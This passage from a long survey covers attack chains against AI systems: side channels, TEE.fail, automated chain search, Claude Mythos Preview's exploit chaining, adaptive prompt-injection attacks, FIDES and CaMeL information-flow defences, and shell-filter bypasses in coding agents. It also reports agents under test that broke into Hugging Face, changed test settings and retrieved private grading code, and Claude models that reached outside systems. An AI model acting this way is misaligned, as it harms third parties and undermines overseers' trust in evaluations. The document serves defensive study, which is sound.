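Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models. Adding fake packets lets the answer stream smoothly but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced fixes by November 2025, while some other providers declined to. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service no longer practical, although the attack still scored 92.9% with the fix. A high score in a balanced test doesn't mean an attack can reliably pick out rare conversations. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the same Azure model without the fix, but if an eavesdropper had tried to catch a tenth of the rare target conversations, only 2.3% of the conversations flagged would have been targets.

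### Shortcuts that depend on the text

Techniques that speed up some requests more than others can also leak information. For example, shared caches let an attacker guess another user's prompt from quick replies. *Whisper Leak* mentions a 2024 attack by Zheng and colleagues that also exploits caches that match prompts by meaning, so the attacker needs only a question similar to the victim's. The attacker has to share an inference server with the victim and send test prompts. Separate caches for each customer would therefore block the attack, but the server would have to repeat some work.

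Speculative decoding leaks information to someone who only watches the network. In this technique, a fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Predictable text comes out in bursts because most guesses are right, while surprising text comes out more slowly. The pattern of bursts can identify the prompt.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reports an attack on four versions of this technique. With the model's randomness setting at 1.0, the attacker identified the prompt 99.6% of the time for REST, 63.6% for BiLD, 61.2% for LADE and 24% for EAGLE. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, which implies a list of 50 possible prompts. Identifying the prompt is more specific than recognising its topic, but an eavesdropper would rarely have such a short list.

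The attack could also extract confidential text from a datastore used for the guesses, at more than 25 tokens a second. This comes closer to the goal of the bus-snooping proposal, since it reveals what data the system holds without needing confidence scores. As fixes, the researchers propose padding the packets and combining the tokens from several steps before sending them.

### What a trusted execution environment promises

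A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets people run a computation on a machine without trusting its owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the owner's software cannot read, and isolates the program from the operating system and other customers. It also provides attestation, which gives a remote user a signed report of what code is running and on what hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

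Intel's TEE for servers is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV. Both protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends this protection to a GPU and depends on a TEE in the CPU.

On the H100, a GPU widely used for AI, the NVIDIA driver encrypts data and commands before they cross the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU. This would stop the bus-snooping attack on that link, because an attached device would see only ciphertext. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but the later B100 encrypts both.

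TEEs are less effective against side channels. According to AMD (2020), SEV does not prevent cache timing attacks or attempts to recognise a program from its memory accesses. Intel (2026) warns that one of TDX's protections can make cache timing more precise. The first step of the two-step model theft might therefore still work against a model on a protected CPU. TEEs would not affect *Whisper Leak*, since the answer still has to leave the machine in packets.

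### How TEE.fail faked the proof of protection

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its TEE cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a processor and its DDR5 memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

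The device exploits deterministic encryption. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. The attacker cannot decrypt it directly but can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their values. For example, if a memory location holds only "yes" or "no", there are just two ciphertexts, and one known answer is enough to tell them apart.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a key that Intel processors use for attestation. When the processor signs a report, it looks up table entries determined by a secret number. The researchers had recorded the ciphertext of each entry, so they could recognise the ones the processor used. One signature was enough to recover the key. They also had to modify the operating system so that the right data passed through their device at the right time.

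An attacker can use this key to sign a report certifying any computer as a genuine, fully updated TDX machine. The researchers combined such a report with a real NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. They could then run an unprotected language-model application while passing the checks for confidential GPU computing.

The attack broke the CPU's half of the proof, and the targeted software did not detect that the GPU's half came from another machine. The attack did not break the GPU's encryption, but a user who relied on the proof would still send private prompts to a machine whose owner could read them. A company that released its model only to attested machines might also hand over the weights, which would make the two-step theft unnecessary.

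An ordinary cloud customer cannot attach a device to the memory, so TEEs remain useful against other customers and remote intruders. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, and Intel told the researchers that a processor update could not change the encryption.

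Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors that they know are in one. Both measures require users to place some trust in the machine's operator, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether TEEs protect the data from changes

The guardrail attack in *Cascade* changes data instead of reading it. Banerjee and colleagues argue that TDX, SEV and NVIDIA's confidential computing would not prevent such tampering because they lack data integrity protection. The vendors' documents show that this is true only for some products and some kinds of integrity.

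One kind of protection is access control, in which the hardware checks who is writing to memory. The original SEV lacked it. The later SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and only the owner may write to that page. This stops a malicious administrator's software from overwriting a guardrail's input, provided the table is secure. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack involving this table that broke the guarantees of SEV-SNP on three generations of AMD processors.

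Rowhammer changes data without writing to it, so access control does not stop it. Detecting the change requires cryptographic integrity checks, in which the processor stores a message authentication code with the data and verifies it when reading the data.

TDX has a mode for each kind. Intel calls them logical integrity, which records only whether a protected program wrote the data, and cryptographic integrity, which adds a 28-bit code to every 64 bytes. A random change would pass the cryptographic check about once in 268 million attempts. Intel (2025) lists the cryptographic mode for its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. This mode uses part of the space normally reserved for ECC, which leaves less room for correcting accidental errors.

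| Protection | Stops or detects writes by other software | Detects bit flips beyond ordinary ECC | Detects replay by a physical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV, SEV-ES | No | No | No |
| SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| TDX, logical integrity | Yes | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Yes | Almost always | No |

In a replay attack, the attacker records data and its valid authentication code, then later puts both back. Intel's code covers the data and its address but not its age, so the old data passes the check.

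NVIDIA (2024) describes a session key that the H100 uses for both encryption and authentication, so the receiver should detect changes made to data on the PCIe link. That protection does not cover bit flips in the H100's own memory. Newer GPUs encrypt their memory, but encryption alone does not detect changes.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) credits the hardware with more protection, saying that it detects replay, corruption and remapping of memory. This overstates the protection in at least the CPU half of the tested system, which used TDX, because Intel's own document says TDX does not protect against replay by physical attackers.

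The other kinds of tampering in *Cascade* have little to do with memory integrity. If the company used ordinary web encryption on its internal connections, it would detect changes made by a malicious network device. Intel's memory protection does not apply to a laser aimed at the processor, because data inside the processor is unencrypted.

Encrypted memory would make the guardrail attack harder even without an integrity check. A flipped bit in the ciphertext scrambles the whole 16-byte block when the processor decrypts it, so an attacker could no longer turn one chosen word into another. The scrambled token number would probably be far outside the model's vocabulary and cause an error. Inflating a mask entry might still work, because the scrambled value is likely to be huge.

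With cryptographic integrity, the processor would return a fixed pattern and mark the data as corrupted. The guardrail would probably crash instead of approving a harmful request, and the attacker would succeed only if the system failed open.

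## Programs and AI agents that search for attack chains

Specialists worked out most of these chains by hand, one system at a time. A large AI system has too many components for a person to check every combination of weaknesses, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Older programs search a map that people prepared in advance. Newer ones use a language model, which can also look for weaknesses and try them out.

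### Attack graphs

Since the late 1990s, security researchers have used attack graphs to find chains in ordinary computer networks. Each node is a state of access, such as being able to send queries or run code on a certain machine. Each edge is an exploit that takes the attacker from one state to another, and a path from the attacker's starting node to the goal is an attack chain.

A small graph for a company's AI assistant might have five nodes and six edges:

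| From | To | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Can send queries | Can write to the database | Injected database command |
| Can send queries | Can run code on a server | Bug in the inference server |
| Can write to the database | Can run code on a server | Planted text that leads an agent to start a program |
| Can write to the database | Has users' private data | Planted text that makes the assistant leak it |
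| Can run code on a server | Has root on the server | Bit flip in GPU memory |
| Has root on the server | Has users' private data | Reading other programs' memory |

An attacker who can send queries has three paths to the private data. The shortest goes through the database alone, another through the inference server and root, and the longest through the database, the server and root. No single fix blocks all three, but the company could block them by fixing two edges: the leak through planted text and the step from running code to root.

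The number of chains grows much faster than the number of flaws. If the attacker could choose from three different flaws for each edge, the graph would contain 18 flaws and 3² + 3³ + 3⁴ = 117 chains. Extra components also add nodes. If every state led directly to every other, the number of paths with m states between the start and the goal would be

Σₖ m! / (m − k)!, for k from 0 to m,

because a path can pass through any k of those states in any order. That gives 16 paths for three intermediate states and nearly 9.9 million for ten.

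Finding out whether any chain exists is much easier. A program can start with what the attacker has, add whatever the usable gadgets provide, and repeat until nothing new appears. With 200 gadgets, this takes at most 20,100 checks.

This shortcut assumes that the attacker never loses anything already gained. That assumption can fail in an AI pipeline, where a crashed query enhancer may restart, and crashing a guardrail that fails closed blocks the request the attacker wants to send. The program then has to track what the attacker has at each moment, and twenty things that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations.

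Drawing the graph is usually the harder problem, because somebody has to decide whether each flaw works in the particular pipeline, and the public catalogue of flaws doesn't include that information. The LangChain flaw, for example, cannot change any data if the database account is read-only. If the graph has wrong or missing edges, the search will report chains that don't work or miss ones that do.

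### How Cascade searches

Banerjee and colleagues also use the name *Cascade* for a search program they propose for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In this program, a language model does much of the work that people have to do in a graph search.

The user supplies a description of the pipeline, the security property to break and the class of attacker. The program also has a catalogue of gadgets, drawn from 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 CVEs in AI software, and an unstated number of hardware attacks.

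The goal and the attacker's class determine where the search begins. For a remote attacker who wants a harmful answer, it begins with jailbreaks. The language model adapts prompts from a collection, and the program tries them on open models such as Llama and Qwen within a limited testing budget. If an attempt fails, the language model receives the result and picks another gadget. For a hardware attacker who wants to disrupt a robot, the search might begin with bit flips and try Rowhammer, a laser and out-of-bounds writes against different components. The program compares the resulting chains on the real pipeline and stops when one works or time runs out.

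The search can include steps that move the attacker into a more powerful class. In an attack graph, the classes would be nodes and these steps would be edges.

The program cannot test every chain. Two hundred gadgets make about 7.9 million ordered chains of three, which would take 15 years to test at one minute each, and a single search for a jailbreak suffix took two hours. A graph search avoids most of this work by discarding gadgets whose requirements don't match. A language model can do something similar from the ordinary text of a CVE entry, so nobody has to rewrite the entry first as a list of what the vulnerability requires and what it gives the attacker.

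The model can also discard a good gadget by mistake, so a search that times out is very weak evidence that no chain exists. A complete graph search that finds nothing does rule out a chain, but only among the gadgets and edges in its graph.

Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often their search succeeds or how many attempts it needs, and they don't compare it with a human expert or a plain graph search. A fair comparison would give all three the same catalogue and the same test pipelines with known chains, then count how many of those chains each one found.

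The paper also describes the order of the search in two ways. In the summary, the program plans a sequence of attack types and then fills in the gadgets, but in the detailed account it tries individual attacks first and forms chains at the end. The difference matters because crashing the query enhancer achieves nothing by itself, so a program that kept only attacks with some visible success might discard it.

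It is also unclear how much the program contributed to the published chains. Banerjee and colleagues write that it "discovered" the LangChain flaw, but the flaw already had a CVE number, so the program probably picked it from the catalogue. They don't make clear whether the program or the researchers came up with the chain against the guardrail.

### Chains that AI has built in ordinary software

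The evidence that AI can build chains within ordinary software is much better. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two to four flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to turn an ordinary user account into root.

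An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory usually also needs a leaked address to know where to write. GPUBreach assumed such a leak, but Mythos Preview found both a flaw that allows such writes and one that leaks an address, and combined them.

In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to gain root with them. More than half of its attempts succeeded, some with the help of other flaws.

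The model also took over a FreeBSD server through a 17-year-old bug that requires no login. To reach the bug, an attacker needs to know two facts about the machine, and guessing them could take billions of attempts. Mythos Preview found that the server gives out nearly all of this information in reply to a different request. That reply is normal behaviour, so a graph built only from CVEs would omit the link. The model then used return-oriented programming, the 2007 technique that gave gadgets their name, and split the attack over six requests because it was too long for one.

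Even after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview could not exploit any Linux kernel flaw remotely. It found an out-of-bounds write in the software that separates cloud customers on the same machine but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Human researchers helped with its most impressive browser chain, in which the attacker gained write access to the kernel when a victim visited a web page.

These results come from Anthropic, the model's developer. Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. However, researchers outside Anthropic designed several other tests of the same model.

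*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Claude Mythos Preview's results on two academic benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model a known bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model can get in exploiting it. ExploitGym does the same with 898 known flaws in Linux, V8 and other software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. AISI reports the model's results on these ranges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and a newer version's results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

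| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Ran its own code with 21 of 41 bugs | The model received the bug and its patch |
| ExploitGym | 157 successes with the intended flaw, 226 by any route | The model received the flaw, and some defences were off |
| The Last Ones, a company network | Finished 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 in May | No active defenders, and the model started inside the network |
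| Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Never finished in April, finished 3 of 10 attempts in May | The same |

The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns one weakness into increasing control. The company network is a better test of long chains because it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need 96% reliability at each step to finish the chain in three of ten attempts, and 98% to finish it in six of ten. A small improvement at each step can therefore double the success rate of the whole chain.

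AISI cautions that it cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The test networks lacked defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In a real company, setting off an alarm at just one of the 32 steps might be enough to get the attacker caught.

Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. For chaining, exploiting flaws probably matters more than finding them, since thousands of minor flaws are already public.

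### How people and AI divide the work

Other teams have built chains with more human involvement. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a system that the security company Quarkslab built to find vulnerabilities. The team tried it on FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling another computer over a network. It found two flaws that together let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

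The Quarkslab system first builds a graph of the target's source code, which agents can query to see how distant functions are connected. Agents then analyse the code, filter the suspected flaws and write small programs to demonstrate them. Chaining and exploitation are separate stages at the end. A human researcher checks every important step, chooses the direction and decides which leads deserve more time.

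Lair argues that a tool that only delivers a conclusion saves little work, because somebody has to redo the analysis to find out whether it is true. Vulnerability reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this. The share that its maintainers could confirm fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, and about a fifth of the reports in 2025 were machine-generated noise. Many of these cited real functions and sounded plausible, so volunteers spent hours on each. Checking a chain should take longer than checking a single flaw, because the chain fails if any link is wrong.

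The amount of human work varies widely. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, discusses an attack on GitLab, a code management platform. An AI system found two memory bugs in a library, but turning them into a takeover still required substantial human work. According to Hacktron AI's *Securing Internet-Critical Software*, a Hacktron researcher had Claude Opus build a chain against an outdated version of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. This took a week, $2,283 in computing charges and, in total, about 20 hours of human help when the model got stuck.

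PentesterLab suggests that AI makes it easier to keep working on weak flaws that a researcher would once have abandoned, and that flaws have not necessarily become more complex. The extra work on weak flaws would make chains more common even if programmers made no more mistakes than before.

None of this work covered faulty memory chips. A model can test a software exploit thousands of times in an isolated container, and a standard tool reliably detects memory errors in software. But GPUThor's attack on error-corrected memory took days to prepare. Automated search will probably make slower progress on hardware links like this one, because each failed attempt takes much longer.

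### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI says five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. People had set the agents a hacking task, but no human attacker directed them to these targets or planned the steps.

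Claude models have also entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. These incidents are weaker evidence about chaining, but they show that an agent searching for attacks needs strict isolation. A company that ran one on its own AI pipeline could end up attacking a supplier or a customer.

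### What defenders gain

A company can use the same methods to test combinations of flaws before it releases a system. This would catch chains that the company would miss by scoring each flaw's severity separately. It would also answer questions that are hard to answer without running the system, such as whether a pipeline fails closed when its guardrail crashes.

The FreeBSD attack shows why trying an exploit is useful. The working exploit showed that the compiler had left a standard protection out of the relevant function. Carlini and colleagues might have concluded that this protection made the bug harmless if they had only read the code.

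A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000, a moderate sum for a large company. They found a 27-year-old bug that lets an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen less serious flaws. The bug was a small chain of two mistakes. The first, a missing check, was normally harmless, but it let an attacker reach the second, which no ordinary input could trigger.

Finding flaws is useful only if somebody repairs them, and repairs have been slow. Anthropic paid contractors to check reports before sending them out, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, so maintainers could probably rely on these ratings to decide what to fix first. Searching for chains might help more, because maintainers could start with a flaw that many chains share.

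All this evidence comes from operating systems, browsers and other conventional programs. *Cascade* presents a method for finding chains in a whole AI pipeline, with retrieval, agents and a guardrail, but no evidence that a company using it would find more chains than its own engineers would without it.

### What attackers gain

Attackers need less skill if a model can combine weaknesses for them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote system and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is strong evidence about the model, but the engineers could program and had access to a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public.

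Criminals have also used AI agents in real attacks. Lair describes an attack that began in December 2025, in which one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took close to 200 million records. Over seven weeks, the attacker typed 1,088 instructions, which led to 5,317 commands. Claude Code carried out about three-quarters of the live exploitation. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (October 2026) reported that criminals had used AI agents to target an estimated 62 organisations, with a human approving the agents' actions.

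The Mexican case shows that AI lets one attacker do far more work, but it is weaker evidence about AI's effect on skill. The attacker gave an average of 22 instructions a day and used no new techniques. Neither case is evidence that a novice has combined minor flaws across the layers of an AI system.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks. This speed strengthens the argument in *Cascade* that attackers can use public CVEs before everyone has installed the fixes, and makes a waiting period before installing updates riskier.

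Some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to weaken, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to keep their value. By this reasoning, a read-only database account should hold up better than a filter that an attacker can defeat by trying enough phrasings.

Limiting access to the strongest models gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi, whose weights have been free to download since November, performs about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model finished the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can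 remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model, so defenders with early access have only those few months to find and repair a chain before attackers can use an open model to find it.

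## What defences at each layer stop, compared across the cases

A defender can stop an attack chain by breaking any one of its links. For each case, the table lists the link that would probably have been easiest to break, although nobody has compared the effort required.

| Case | What the attacker starts with | Layers crossed | Cheapest link to break | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail bypass | Requests, and a program on the guardrail's machine | All three | Unpatched bug in the query enhancer | In parts, with simulated bit flips |
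| GPUBreach | A program on the GPU | Hardware, software | Missing length check in the driver | Whole, except for finding one address |
| False knowledge through LangChain | Questions to the assistant | Software, application | Database account's write permission | In parts |
| EchoLeak | An email to an employee | Application, software | Automatic loading of images | Whole, in a product |
| AutoJack | A web page that an agent opens | Application, software | Command in the connection request | Whole, in a development version |
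| Triton takeover | A network connection to the server | Software | Error message that names private memory | Whole, through a similar chain at a contest |
| LiteLLM packages | A stolen token or leaked key | Software | Automatic installation of the newest version | Whole, in real attacks |
| Stealing training data or a model | A device on the wires, or co-location | Hardware, application | Unencrypted link or shared hardware | Only proposed |

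In every case except the last, where the attacker only listens, a component trusts input from a neighbour. The NVIDIA driver trusts messages from the GPU, the database trusts LangChain, and AutoGen Studio trusts connections from its own computer. This trust is harmless until an attacker controls the neighbour.

The cases differ most in where the attacker starts. In five, the attacker starts outside the system, and four of those led to a complete attack on real software. The three that involve hardware require the attacker to have a program or device on the right machine. Of these, only GPUBreach worked nearly end to end, in a laboratory. Nobody has shown a remote attacker causing a hardware fault starting from a chat window.

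In the 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues pointed out that software and hardware defences are often designed against different attackers. A trusted execution environment, for example, protects a trusted program from a hostile operating system, while a prompt injection filter looks for malicious text and relies on the operating system being trustworthy. Both can work as designed while an attack succeeds. EchoLeak would still have worked if Copilot had run in a trusted execution environment with encrypted memory.

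### Why trained filters fail against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a filter on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can reword a failed attempt and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks generated texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

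Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The success rate of attacks against it rose from as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to over 95% on adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

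A filter trained on known attacks learns to recognise those attacks, but an attacker can write something different. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office text. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A detector that blocked such texts would also block a lot of real work.

The automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see, so the 90% figures may overstate a real attacker's success. But the human contestants had only limited feedback and still beat every defence they faced. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a lower success rate for adaptive attacks, up to 50%, against some of the same defences on a small Qwen model.

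Developers have had more success training the main models to resist injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

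Even a 0.5% success rate is not very safe if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 139 of them would have just over a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹³⁹). Real attempts aren't fully independent, but successes in the contest rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. But the contestants had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger.

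By autumn 2026, attacks from this contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that wrote new attacks, sharing notes and their best attempts. Even the most robust models tested remained vulnerable to the strongest version of this attack. All the models were much less resistant when a more capable model wrote the attacks, so a good test result may not last.

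Those results leave out some protection that real products have, because the researchers had switched off the Gemini defences outside the model. The attackers' goal was also easier than in the contest, since any specified tool call unrelated to the user's request counted, even a harmless one. Kurakin and colleagues defend this choice by noting that harmless steps can combine into an attack. For example, ransomware can consist of the routine tasks of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

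A check outside the model can be much more reliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups for keeping a model from revealing secrets. The only one that worked used ordinary code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is probably easiest when the exact secrets are known in advance, whereas in EchoLeak any sentence in the employee's documents could have been the secret.

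### How information-flow control handles a request

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and refuses actions that the labels don't permit, without trying to recognise attacks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system with one label for whether the data is trusted and another for who may read it.

When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

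Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Ben:

1. The planning model asks to read the emails. FIDES labels their text untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted.
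3. The planner asks to send the second variable to Ben. Ordinary code checks that the action and the recipient came from trusted text, and that Ben may read the emails.
4. If the check passes, FIDES inserts the summary and sends the message.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, only the second model reads it. That model might write a misleading summary, but it can't send anything or change the recipient.

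Some requests depend on what the emails say, such as "add a meeting if anyone has asked for one". For these, the planner can query the second model for a yes or no. A malicious email could still cause an unwanted meeting to be added to the calendar, but a single yes or no is too little to carry a new instruction to the planner.

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH, uses the same separation, but its planner writes the whole plan as a short program before any untrusted data arrives. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records whenever the program calls a tool.

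FIDES as tested would need one more rule to stop EchoLeak. It checked tool calls but treated answers to the user as harmless, and EchoLeak sent out the secret in an image address inside an answer. Costa and colleagues explain that the system can check answers too.

### What it costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel, banking and chat. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With the rules on, none succeeded. This zero means more than a filter's would, because the check doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email. But the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks:

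| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Chat | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% when the ordinary agent had to follow the rules. The ordinary agent does worse because it reads untrusted text directly, and the rules then block many of its later actions. Some failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules should prevent. Others come from the model's mistakes in handling variables, and with the stronger o1 model FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

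CaMeL also seems to reduce performance less with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a benchmark of professional tasks, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those tests separated the plan from the data but did not turn on any rules about where data may go. With those rules on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks in tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

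The choice of rules strongly affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33% of AgentDojo tasks under the FIDES rules and 63% under a different policy based on where the data came from. A system can also ask a person to approve an action that fails the check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that an agent without information-flow control needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as agents with it, while completing the same number of tasks.

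### When several protected agents work together

In compound systems, one agent often delegates work to others, and protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, and both correctly treated it as untrusted. But the second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which trusted the whole request because the second agent was its user. The third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

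The fix is to give agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and to keep the labels on the data as it moves between agents. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and 0% with the two channels. The tests used fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defence, so these percentages are less informative than the flaw.

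Keeping the labels causes label creep. Once an agent with memory has seen sensitive data, it must treat everything it later produces as sensitive. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks and found that labels spread less when agents could talk directly instead of passing data through others. But if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement did not prevent label creep, so somebody has to decide when it is safe to remove a label.

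### Faults beneath the program that enforces the rule

Banerjee and colleagues pointed out that guardrails can't detect faults in the software or hardware that runs them, and label checks have the same weakness.

A label that separates trusted from untrusted data needs only one bit. If an out-of-bounds write or Rowhammer changed that bit, FIDES would enforce its rules using the wrong label. Nobody has demonstrated this, and changing the right bit in time would probably be as hard as in the guardrail attack. A poisoned package would be a more practical way around the rules. If it ran in the same process as FIDES, it could read every hidden variable and send the contents out without making a tool call for FIDES to check.

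Costa and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They assume that the models, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. They also do not address side channels such as timing and packet length, so an eavesdropper could work out the topic of a conversation from these even if the agent obeyed every rule.

### Why matching command strings is weak

Coding agents often run commands with all of the user's permissions through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Many agents first compare each command with a list of dangerous patterns. *GuardFall*, for which the security company Adversa AI tested this filter in 11 popular open-source agents, explains that the filter checks each command before the shell removes quotation marks, fills in variables and evaluates some parts. A command that looks harmless to the filter can therefore become dangerous after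 these changes. Some dangerous commands need no disguise, because many everyday programs can delete or overwrite files if given the right option.

Adversa AI found a way to exploit 10 of the 11 agents, but only five of those 10 had a command filter. Three of these filters matched patterns against the command's raw text, and one of them, Goose's, missed 22 of 23 test commands. The other two split the command into parts first, which prevented some bypasses. The remaining five agents had no filter or relied on a container that users can switch off.

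An attack also succeeds only if the model issues the command and nobody checks it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the live tests, refused direct requests to delete files but complied when the same command was part of a project's build instructions. Automatic approval is common on build servers, where no person is present to confirm each step.

The eleventh agent, Continue, asks the user when it can't tell what a command will do. It splits the command as the shell would and looks for parts the shell will fill in later. In Continue's normal mode inside a code editor, none of 24 attack commands ran without permission. But on the command line, an automatic option turns "ask" into "allow", and 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) therefore overstates Continue's protection when it reports that Continue blocked every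 bypass.

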